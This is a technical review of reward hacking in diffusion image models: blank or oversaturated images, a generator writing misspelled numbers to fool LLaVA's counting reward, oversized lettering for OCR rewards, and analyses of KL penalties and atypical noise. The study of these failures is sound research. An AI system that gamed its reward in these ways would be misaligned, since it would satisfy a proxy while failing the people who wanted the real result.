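File size, like brightness, has roughly known extremes. A blank image gives the smallest file and pure noise the largest. When the model is trained to reduce file size, the background tends to disappear first, because a plain background makes the file smaller without removing the animal. The image still matches the prompt, so this early change is a hack only if the user also wanted scenery.

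With further training to produce large files, the model eventually stopped drawing anything recognisable and produced only noise. Black and colleagues show this separately from their main results, as an example of over-optimisation.

Clark and colleagues saw something similar when they maximised JPEG's reconstruction error instead of file size. The images first gained fine detail in both subject and background. With too much optimisation, texture dominated and the subject became harder to make out. One octopus had more than eight arms. The reward may have encouraged this, because extra arms add edges, which are hard to compress. But image generators often draw the wrong number of limbs anyway, so one picture isn't enough to tell.

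Zhai and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, small files, by running 50 rounds of noise optimisation on the prompts "generate an image of a blue pig" and "generate an image of a yellow rabbit". DNO left the image almost blank, while MIRA-DPO shrank the file but kept the animal's main features.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to their method keeping images close to what the base model would produce. Alternatively, MIRA-DPO may have optimised file size less strongly, since it ignores the size of the winning margin. Comparing the two methods at the same file size would help to separate these explanations. The evidence is limited to example images for two prompts, so it shows that DNO can erase the subject but not how often this happens.

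### Writing the number instead of drawing it

File size doesn't depend on the prompt, but Black and colleagues' LLaVA reward does. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers the question "what is happening in this image?" in a short sentence, and BERTScore measures how close that sentence is in meaning to the prompt.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Black and colleagues use the version called recall, which looks for the best match in the description for each word of the prompt:

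reward = average over prompt words p of [ the highest cos(p, d) among description words d ]

If the description omits a detail from the prompt, the reward falls because some word of the prompt has no good match. Extra details in the description barely lower it, because the average covers only the words of the prompt.

In the main experiment, which used prompts about animals doing human activities, the images matched their prompts much better as training progressed. The improvement carried over to activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam. The increase in reward looked less impressive because small differences in BERTScore can correspond to large differences in what an image shows.

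The generator's training data may not be the only reason these images became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple, cartoon-like images more easily. If so, part of the reward came from making images easier for LLaVA to describe, and a user who wanted a photograph would have got a less realistic image. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

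Prompts of the form "n animals" produced a much clearer hack. The generator began to write text that loosely resembled the requested number instead of drawing the right number of animals. In the published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, which means fooling a vision model with writing inside an image.

The reward formula helps explain why this works. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes the image as "a group of turtles". The word "turtles" has a perfect match, but "six" does not. If writing in the image leads LLaVA to mention "six", the reward rises whether there are six turtles or eight, because the calculation doesn't count the animals directly. The spelling doesn't have to be right, as long as LLaVA interprets the letters as the number.

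DDPO didn't need any information about LLaVA's weaknesses to find this shortcut. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws marks that look like lettering, and if those images scored higher, DDPO would have reinforced the marks. The picture of the turtles still looks much like an ordinary generated image, so the main problem seems to be the reward rather than a drift towards images that LLaVA can't interpret. Black and colleagues don't report how many of the images contained such writing.

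They saw a milder problem with counting in another experiment, where they trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic score as a held-out measure. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had begun to fall for "four wolves in the park", the only prompt that specified a number above one. There was only one counting prompt, so this could easily be a coincidence.

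### When the reward is legible text

Writing can also be the goal. Many image generators struggle to spell, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads text from images, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their prompts asked for a sign with a given text. The reward was

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text and N_e is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. If the sign should read "speed" but reads "sped", one letter is missing and the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

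This is a reasonable measure of spelling, but it ignores the rest of the image. A small sign in a detailed street scene and a blank page with huge letters can both score 1. The huge letters are easier for the OCR program to read, so they are a safer way to get the full score.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes what happens when this training goes too far, based on tests of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. Text took up a growing share of the image until the model optimised only for correct lettering, while scene richness, variety and match to the prompt collapsed. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports a severe loss of image quality when two other training methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, optimised the OCR reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the same comparison, Flow-GRPO kept a higher image quality than the paper's own method but reached a substantially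 lower OCR reward.

The OCR program can also mark down good text. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an image whose words were correct to a human reader but scored only 0.50 because they were so slanted. Training on such a reward discourages decorative lettering even when people can read it.

The GDRO paper also tested whether people preferred images with higher OCR scores. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, GDRO, then asked people to pick the best image on three criteria. The number after each method is its OCR score.

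| Choice | Most accurate text | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered FLUX.1-dev | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO, 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The model with the highest OCR score came last for both prompt match and quality. In most comparisons, people saw no difference in text accuracy between the three trained models. Raising Flow-GRPO's score from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore brought little noticeable improvement in the text, while the share of people who thought its images were best fell by about half. This is strong evidence of hacking, although it comes from researchers comparing their own method with a competitor.

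Liu and colleagues report much better results for Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 59% to 92%, and automatic measures of image quality did not fall. Both findings may be correct. Liu and colleagues used a different generator and a KL penalty to keep it close to the base model, and they credit this penalty with preventing hacking. They also measured image quality on DrawBench, a general set of prompts, which could miss much of the problem if a model enlarges text only when a prompt asks for text.

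### Object detectors

The risk of reward hacking with an object detector depends partly on how its output becomes a reward. When Clark and colleagues rewarded the summed confidence of OWL-ViT's strawberry detections for the prompt "a bowl of fruit", fine-tuning produced bowls with more and more strawberries. Each extra strawberry raises the reward, however many are already in the bowl, so someone who wanted strawberries in a mixed bowl would eventually get a worse image.

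They also reversed the reward so that it penalised people in images of a farmers' market. Most of the original images had people in the background, but after fine-tuning, the model's images showed only vegetables. Removing people was the stated goal, so this is successful optimisation, but it would be a hack if the user also wanted the market to look busy.

For prompts that specify a number, Liu and colleagues used a reward with a natural stopping point:

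r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

N_gen is the number of objects the detector finds and N_ref is the number requested. For "a photo of two trains", two trains score 1 and three score 0.5, so extra trains lower the reward. When a prompt specifies a colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

These rewards are based on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check generated images. Training on them raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. The training again used a KL penalty, and the automatic quality measures changed little. The test excluded prompts that only reversed the order of two objects in a training prompt, so these near-duplicates don't explain the gain.

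However, a detector's output is weak evidence of how good the objects look. Wang, Chen and colleagues checked their models with UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that others had fine-tuned to score images. The table shows UnifiedReward's ratings for the models trained on the GenEval reward.

| Model and GenEval score | Match to the prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered FLUX.1-dev | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
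| GDRO, 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |

With the detector reward, coherence and style got worse but the match to the prompt improved, even though Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the last model as severely hacked. The detector reward therefore seems to have kept improving what it was meant to measure. With the OCR reward, the rating for prompt match rose slightly from 3.26 to 3.29 at an OCR score of 0.87, but then dropped to 3.12 at 0.95. The differences are small, though, and UnifiedReward is itself a learned reward with errors.

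A classifier can be easier to fool than a person because it relies on different features. Clark and colleagues showed this deliberately by fine-tuning a generator so that a standard image classifier would label its mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. The classifier evidently relied heavily on texture, so the generator could get the label "cat" without drawing a cat.

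### Gains on one score, losses on others

Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of reward in one training set-up, but the model they trained, Janus-Pro, is autoregressive rather than a diffusion model. Instead of starting from noise, it produces an image as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. The results are useful for studying the rewards, but they can't show how often a diffusion model would fail in the same way.

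They trained it separately on four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but they show only the first 1,200 for HPS because that run's scores on various measures began to collapse soon afterwards.

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present and arranged correctly. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned judge raised that reward's own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a predictor of image quality. These two rewards also led to simpler scenes with the main object in the centre, which are probably the easiest for a detector or judge to recognise. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains, but the colours were still too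 strong.

Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards, not just HPS. One image merges a human body with a bear's head. Combining two rewards can't prevent such errors if neither reliably detects malformed objects.

The benchmark results are more mixed than those images suggest. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of realism on WISE for two Janus-Pro models, with about one billion and seven billion parameters.

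| Reward used in training | Realism, 1 billion | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic on average, despite the distortions. For the larger model, HPS and Grounding DINO each reduced realism, but the judge and the combination increased it slightly. The smaller model's images were much less realistic to begin with, so it may have had more room to improve with almost any reward.

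### Can the rewards recognise a distorted object?

Hong and colleagues tested this directly with 202 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had identified visible artefacts, such as distorted shapes, in only one. The table shows how often each reward gave the higher score to the artefact-free image. The last column counts a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing would give about 0.50.

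| Reward | Artefact-free image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would typically give 101 correct answers, give or take about 7. HPS and DeQA therefore do no better than guessing on this test. The aesthetic score does worse: it rates the flawed image higher in 58% of pairs, which is unlikely to be chance alone. MANIQA, another predictor of image quality, does slightly worse still, with 80 correct answers.

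The detector and the fine-tuned judge fail differently, by giving both images the same score. Grounding DINO did this in 71% of all pairs. When its scores differed, it scored the artefact-free image higher in 46 of 59 cases, or 78%. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", for example, it scored both images 0.4 and the fine-tuned judge scored both 1.0, while HPS scored the flawed image slightly higher, at 0.336 to 0.329.

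These ties affect training because a group-relative method gives two images with the same reward the same advantage, so the update does not favour the undamaged object. A reward that more often scores the flawed image higher, as the aesthetic score did in this test, could push the model towards distortion. This is less certain, because the images in a pair could also differ in colour or composition, and those differences, rather than the artefacts, may have affected the score.

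## Why do the images become unrealistic?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for unrealistic images: the objective rewards only a high score, the reward is inaccurate for unusual images, and the generator makes mistakes when it starts from unusual noise. All three problems can affect the same image. But each explanation implies that different rewards and methods should produce unrealistic images, so experiments can partly separate them.

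### An objective with one winner

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that if a model maximises its average reward and nothing else, the best it can do is produce the same image every time. The argument takes two lines. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces image x for a given prompt, and let r_max be the highest reward that any image can earn. Then

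Σ_x p(x) r(x) ≤ Σ_x p(x) r_max = r_max

The model's average reward equals r_max only if p(x) = 0 for every image x that scores below r_max. If only one image has the highest score, the optimal model always produces that image.

This happens because the average reward scores images one at a time, with no term for how they differ from each other. Shifting probability from the second-best image to the best one therefore always raises the average reward. The proof doesn't depend on the training method or on what the reward measures.

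Jena and colleagues call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but their proof shows that a loss of variety is inevitable, even if the highest-scoring image is excellent. The proof accounts for unrealistic images only when the highest-scoring image is itself unrealistic, as it is for brightness, where a blank white rectangle scores highest.

This distinction helps with a disagreement about whether the reward is to blame. Clark and colleagues argued that reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards. They tried to prevent it with dropout, which switches off a random part of the reward network each time it scores an image, but the images still collapsed even with more than 95% of the network switched off. Jena and colleagues reply that the reward isn't at fault, because a reward with dropout, averaged over all the random choices, is just another fixed reward with its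 own highest-scoring image. Jena and colleagues are right about variety, since no reward that scores images one at a time can preserve it. Clark and colleagues still have a point about realism, because the reward determines which image scores highest.

The proof covers an unrestricted setting, in which the model can adopt any distribution of images at all. This leaves out several things:

- A real network may be unable to produce only the winning image. Fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and so restricts the model further. Jena and colleagues still found severe collapse with LoRA. When they tuned SDXL on PickScore, its images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost the variation in pose and background that the base model had shown with the same starting noise.
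- Many images may share the highest score. Any mixture of them is then optimal, and the model can keep some variety. This hardly matters for brightness, but every image with correctly spelled text gets full marks from a text reader.
- Optimisation may stop early or get stuck. Tang and colleagues show this with a toy diffusion model that produces points on a ring instead of images. They optimised the noise for a wavy reward with many local peaks, and after 100 steps the points had gathered around these peaks, not just the highest one.

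Noise optimisation runs a separate search for each image, so two searches for the same prompt can produce different images. The proof describes the optimum of the objective, but an experiment may stop well short of it.

### How far a KL penalty lets the model move

One way to change the objective is to charge the model for moving away from the base model's distribution, p_0:

maximise over p: Σ_x p(x) r(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_0), with KL(p ‖ p_0) = Σ_x p(x) log( p(x) / p_0(x) )

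The number β sets the price. To find the optimum, define

p*(x) = p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p_0(x) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) turns the whole objective into

β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = p*. Ideal guidance with λ = 1/β would also sample from this distribution.

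Under this formula, p* can't produce an image that the base model can never produce, because p_0(x) = 0 for that image. It also keeps the relative frequency of images with the same reward. For example, if a white duck and a black duck on snow are equally bright, and the base model draws the black duck ten times as often for the prompt "black duck", then p* does too. Without the penalty, the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

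The penalty doesn't guarantee ordinary images, however. Suppose brightness under the base model follows a bell curve with mean m = −0.12 and standard deviation s = 0.1, roughly the values for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on animal prompts. Multiplying this curve by exp(brightness/β) and completing the square gives another bell curve, with

mean = m + s²/β, standard deviation = s, KL = (s/β)² / 2

The mean moves by s/β standard deviations. When β is 0.05, it moves by 2 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 2²/2 = 2 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). When β is 0.01, it moves by 10 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 50 nats.

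Best-of-N provides a comparison because its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N if no two images have the same reward. For N = 50, this gives 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 nats. For noise optimisation, the table uses the mean brightness of 0.945 that Zhai and colleagues report for DNO.

| Method | Mean brightness | Standard deviations above the base mean | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.08 | 2 | 2 |
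| Best-of-50 | 0.105 | 2.25 | 2.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.88 | 10 | 50 |
| DNO | 0.945 | 10.7 | At least 57 |

DNO's value is a minimum, because no distribution with the same mean brightness can have a lower KL divergence than p*. At 2 nats, an image from the new distribution is typically about seven times as likely under that distribution as under the base model. At 50 nats, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, and best-of-N would need about 10²² draws to reach that divergence.

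The larger values are rough because brightness can't follow the bell curve exactly that far from the mean. For β = 0.01, about 12% of the curve lies above pure white. Still, the example shows that a weak penalty can allow nearly as much movement as no penalty. With β at 0.01, an extra 0.1 of brightness multiplies an image's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty does little to favour ordinary images unless the brighter image is extremely rare.

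### A reward that misjudges unusual images

The second possible cause is the reward model, which Zhai and colleagues consider unreliable on images unlike those the base model originally produces.

An invented example shows how an accurate predictor can go wrong in this way. Suppose colour strength, s, runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary images, and people's liking for an image is 4 + 3s − s². The best straight-line fit to the ordinary images is 4.17 + 2s.

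| Colour strength | People's liking | Predicted liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 10.17 |

On ordinary images, the predictor is never wrong by more than 0.17 points, so a test on held-out photographs would reveal almost no problem. An optimiser that maximises the predicted score improves the image up to a colour strength of 1.5, then makes it worse. By the time the predicted score passes 10, people like the image no better than one with no colour.

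The real aesthetic predictor is a linear function of CLIP's image embedding, not of colour strength, so its errors will vary in a more complicated way. But the example follows the same pattern as the experiments with aesthetic scores, in which colours first became richer and then oversaturated.

Other learned rewards are also poor guides for optimisation. Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, and the tuned models had lower CLIP scores than the base models. The images became more cartoon-like, even for prompts that asked for a photo. Both rewards take the prompt into account, so including the prompt in a reward doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

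Reward models don't overrate every kind of unusual image. Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score for the prompt "black duck" and found that the image was less likely to go out of distribution than when they optimised brightness. They think this is mainly because the aesthetic score itself penalises out-of-distribution images. This finding can be consistent with that of Zhai and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because a predictor may give a low score to a blank or garbled picture and still give far too high a score to an oversaturated one. The optimiser would then avoid blank or garbled pictures but move towards oversaturated ones.

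Prediction errors cannot explain why optimising for brightness makes images unrealistic, because brightness is calculated exactly, as the average of the pixel values. Even an exact reward can be hacked if it leaves out something the user wanted, and average brightness does not depend on the prompt. More ratings might correct a predictor's errors on oversaturated images, but more data would not fix this omission.

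### Where Gaussian noise lies

Tang and colleagues blame the generator's response to unusual noise. During training, the network saw only Gaussian noise, so it may make large errors when an optimiser gives it something else. To see what counts as unusual, consider a vector z of n independent Gaussian numbers. Its probability density is

density(z) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖z‖²/2)

This is highest when every number in z is zero, yet a random draw practically never comes close to the all-zero vector. The chance of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and there is very little volume near zero. The volume available at distance ρ from zero grows in proportion to ρ^(n−1), so the probability density of the length ρ is proportional to

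ρ^(n−1) · exp(−ρ²/2)

The first factor rises with ρ, the second falls, and their product peaks at ρ = √(n − 1). According to Hwang and colleagues, the noise for FLUX has 65,536 numbers, so its typical length is 256. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7, so nearly every draw has a length between 254 and 258.

A biased coin behaves similarly. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. In practice, about 600 tosses land heads, because there are vastly more sequences of that kind.

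Noise can have the right length and still be atypical. Tang and colleagues filled a quarter of a noise vector with random numbers and copied them into the other three quarters. The vector has about the usual length, but random sampling would never produce four identical parts. A test for typical noise therefore has to check for patterns as well as length.

Tang and colleagues use two concentration inequalities, which limit how far certain averages are likely to stray from their expected values. They cut z into m pieces, z_1 to z_m, of k numbers each. For genuine Gaussian noise, the average of the pieces should be close to zero:

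Pr[ ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i‖ > M ] < p_1(M) = min{ 2 exp(−mM²/(2k)), 1 }

The numbers within a piece should also have a variance of about 1 and be uncorrelated with each other. In symbols, the average of z_i z_iᵀ should be close to the identity matrix I_k, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Pr[ ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ − I_k‖ > M ] < p_2(M) = min{ 2 exp(−m · d²/2), 1 }, with d = max{ √(1 + M) − 1 − √(k/m), 0 }

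(The paper prints "max" where these formulas have "min". That must be a slip, because it would make every bound at least 1.)

To test a vector z, one measures how far its averages are from the expected values and uses these distances as M. A tiny p_1 or p_2 means that random noise would almost never deviate this far. Tang and colleagues normally use pieces of two numbers. Since independent numbers have no preferred order, they repeat the test on 100 random reorderings of z and use the lowest bound as their indicator, P(z).

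Two examples with n = 65,536 and k = 2 show what the inequalities detect. The all-zero vector passes the test of the average perfectly, but its variance is 0 instead of 1, so M = 1 in the second inequality and p_2 is about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁵. Adding 0.05 to every number in ordinary noise with an average of zero raises the length only from 256 to about 256.3, which is well within the normal range, but p_1 falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

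A shift like this might be how the optimiser brightens a picture, but Tang and colleagues don't report how the average changed in their experiments.

### Does unusual noise spoil the picture?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments with hand-constructed noise, because they involve no reward. Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 the prompt "black duck" with three kinds of noise. Ordinary noise produced a normal image, an all-zero vector produced nothing recognisable, and noise with repeated values produced a poor image. Hwang and colleagues tested FLUX with the prompt "A car". Noise with the right spread of individual values but a regular pattern gave a visibly degraded image, while noise with the right spread and no regular pattern gave a clean one.

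These examples show that unusual noise can ruin an image by itself, but optimised noise may not do the same damage, because an all-zero vector is much more unusual than anything an optimiser is likely to find in 50 steps. For example, the black duck that turned white was still recognisable as a duck long after P(z) had fallen almost to zero.

Tang and colleagues' ring gives a cleaner test of an optimised result. They trained the toy model to spread points evenly over a ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2, then optimised the noise for the reward

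r(x) = −(x_1 − 1.4)² − (x_2 − 1.4)²

This reward is highest at (1.4, 1.4), about 1.98 from the centre and well outside the ring. The highest-reward point on the ring is on its outer edge, at about (0.85, 0.85). All the points started on the ring, but after 1,000 steps of optimisation they had all left it, and their P(z) had fallen from high to near zero.

The reward in this example is exact everywhere, so a faulty reward model can't be the cause. The objective explains why the optimiser pulls the points towards (1.4, 1.4), but not how they can leave the ring. A generator that had learned the ring perfectly should return points on or very close to it for any noise. Tang and colleagues also note that a point at the edge of the distribution often stops responding to changes in the noise, which should stop the optimiser there. The points left anyway, probably because the network makes errors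 on unusual noise.

The ring example has only two dimensions, so it can't show how often this happens with images, which have hundreds of thousands. The best evidence for images comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared pictures of black rabbits and white chickens made with and without a noise penalty. At almost equal reward, the pictures made without the penalty were more likely to have the wrong colour. Reward therefore can't explain the difference, and the noise is the most likely cause.

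### Can ordinary-looking noise give an unusual picture?

Zhai and colleagues object that the noise is the wrong place to look. They point out that a tiny change in the noise can greatly change the image, and prove a version of this for a simplified generator in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds noise with variance σ². If θ is greater than 1 and there are many steps, two starting values z_1 and z_2 lead to distributions whose KL divergence is approximately

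(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z_1 − z_2)²

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 but about 50 nats for θ = 100. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, a small distance between noise vectors doesn't guarantee similar images.

This is a good argument against relying on the distance from the original noise. It has less bearing on whether the noise is typical, because two ordinary noise vectors also give different images, and both may be realistic, as when one black duck is replaced by another.

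More directly, tests such as P(z) can miss a problem because rare noise vectors don't necessarily have unusual averages or correlations. For a given prompt, the image is a function of the noise. If the base model would produce an image as bright as DNO's only once in 10²⁵ draws, then the noise vectors that lead to such images have a combined probability of one in 10²⁵. An optimiser with hundreds of thousands of numbers to adjust may find a combination that passes every standard test of randomness and still makes the picture white. This could help explain why DNO reached extreme brightness in Zhai and colleagues' experiments even with Tang and colleagues' noise penalty switched on.

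The network's new weights cause the failures seen after fine-tuning, such as D3PO's almost completely black images. Unusual noise can't explain these failures either, because a fine-tuned model starts from freshly drawn Gaussian noise, which is typical.

### Which explanation fits which reward?

| Reward | Highest-scoring images | Does the reward misjudge images? | Role of unusual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
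| Brightness and darkness | Blank white or black | No, but it ignores the prompt | Large in noise optimisation, none in fine-tuning |
| Small JPEG files | Blank, in any colour | No, but it ignores the prompt | Not separately tested |
| Aesthetic score | Unknown | Yes, especially far from the rated images | Smaller than for brightness |
| Text readers and object detectors | Often many images with the same score | Sometimes, and it ignores much of the picture | None in the fine-tuning experiments |

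For brightness and darkness, the objective is enough to explain the blank images. The reward measures both accurately, and fine-tuning reached nearly the same extreme as noise optimisation without any unusual noise. The noise does affect the images produced before that extreme, including whether a moderately bright picture still shows a black rabbit.

With the aesthetic score, the reward's own errors seem to matter more. P(z) fell much less than it did with brightness, and Tang and colleagues made their noise penalty a tenth as strong because they saw less need for it. But unusual noise still does some damage, since Hwang and colleagues' noise penalty raised both the aesthetic score and the held-out scores.

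The collapse proof applies least well to rewards from text readers and object detectors, because many different images can earn the full score. A model trained to spell correctly could keep producing detailed street scenes and still be optimal. It produces huge letters instead, probably because training reinforces whatever earns the full score most reliably while the model still makes mistakes.

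## Does withholding the gradient prevent reward hacking?

Withholding the reward's gradient doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it slows it and may keep an optimiser away from flaws that only a very precise change to the image can exploit. Black-box methods have produced images that were almost completely black, had numbers written above miscounted turtles, or were filled with oversized letters. None of the studies discussed here sets out to compare black-box and gradient-based images at the same score, so it is unclear whether the black-box ones are any better.

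*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are easier to hack. Similarly, the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) links fine-tuning on differentiable rewards to over-optimisation, but DDPO to high variance and instability. The argument is plausible because the gradient shows which tiny change to each pixel raises the score fastest, and people may not see that change as an improvement, or notice it at all.

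### A narrow spike on a broad slope

An invented reward with one variable shows what a black-box method might avoid:

r(x) = x + exp( −(x − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.01²) )

Let x be the strength of an image's colours. The first term represents a broad flaw, in which the score keeps rising with x even after the colours become too strong. The second term adds a spike at x = 0.5 that is one point high and a few hundredths wide. This spike represents a precise pattern that the reward model happens to overrate.

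An optimiser that follows the exact gradient from x = 0.4 in very small steps climbs the slope to the spike and stops at its top, with a score of 1.5, because the reward falls steeply just past that point.

A policy gradient instead estimates the slope of the average reward over a spread of images. If x follows a bell curve with centre μ and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is

J(μ) = μ + 0.0995 · exp( −(μ − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.0101) )

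Averaging makes the spike about ten times lower and ten times wider.

| Position | Slope of the reward | Slope of the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.49 | 61.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.51 | −59.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average reward never slopes downwards, so the policy gradient passes the spike and keeps climbing, and the colours get stronger without limit. If people like the image best at x = 1.5, the policy gradient passes that point too. The optimiser stuck on the spike has exploited a strange pattern, but its colours are still moderate.

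Brightness has a constant gradient, so averaging has no spikes to remove and leaves the broad slope intact. This is consistent with DDPO and D3PO reaching extreme brightness values without using the gradient.

### Gradient-based fine-tuning also averages

The example makes the policy gradient look safer than it is, because fine-tuning by backpropagation also maximises an average over random noise. For a smooth reward, the slope of that average has two equivalent forms:

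dJ/dμ = average of r′(μ + σξ) = average of r(μ + σξ) · ξ/σ

Here ξ is a random number from a standard bell curve. Backpropagation estimates the first average and a policy gradient estimates the second, so with enough samples both would pass the spike. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) similarly says that either method can optimise the same reward with a KL penalty, and that the ideal solution is the same for both. Any difference in the final images would then come from imperfect training. Noise optimisation is more exposed to spikes because it follows the reward of a single image without averaging.

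With few samples, backpropagation gives a noisier estimate than a policy gradient at the centre of the spike. The true slope of the average there is 1. An estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of about 19 with backpropagation and 1.7 with a policy gradient that subtracts the mean reward. Backpropagation is noisier because a sample on the side of the spike can have a slope of 60 or −60. With four samples per update, the batch size in Clark and colleagues' smaller experiments, the standard deviation with backpropagation would still be about 9.

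The policy gradient loses this advantage when the reward rises steadily along one fixed pattern of pixels. Backpropagation finds such a pattern from a single image, but a policy gradient has to pick it out from random variation. If it could change all n pixel values independently, the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient after N images would be roughly

√( N / (N + n) )

For a 512 by 512 image, this is about 0.02 after 256 images and 0.24 after 50,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real fine-tuning changes weights that affect many pixels at once, but they suggest why a black-box method might take a long time to find a faint pattern. The protection weakens as the method scores more images.

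It also weakens if the images become more alike. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the spike would keep 71% of its height after averaging, which is enough to trap a policy gradient too. A model that has lost much of its variety could therefore become vulnerable to flaws that averaging had hidden.

### Does flattening the reward help?

The best evidence that sharp gradients contribute to hacking comes from *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. The researchers compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image changes a classifier's answer. They measure a reward's sharpness by how far the score can fall when the image changes slightly:

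sharpness = average of [ r(x) − lowest r(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ < ρ ]

In practice, they estimate the lowest score by taking one step of length ρ against the gradient.

When Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned on HPSv2, the reward's sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two held-out measures. The held-out scores therefore tended to be lower when the reward was sharper. This doesn't establish that sharpness caused the decline, since both could have changed because training continued.

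Their remedy, RSA-FT, uses the gradient of a flattened reward. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate an image and compute the reward's gradient.
2. Shift the image slightly in the direction that lowers the reward.
3. Shift the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward.
4. Compute a new gradient with both shifts in place, and use it to update the original weights.

The reward model needs no retraining. The researchers added RSA-FT to four methods that fine-tune with the reward's gradient. One of them, Clark and colleagues' DRaFT-LV, backpropagates through only the last denoising step and averages over several noisy copies of the image. The others differ mainly in which denoising steps they backpropagate through. The table shows scores on the HPSv2 test prompts without and with RSA-FT.

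| Method | HPSv2.1, used in training | PickScore, held out | ImageReward, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
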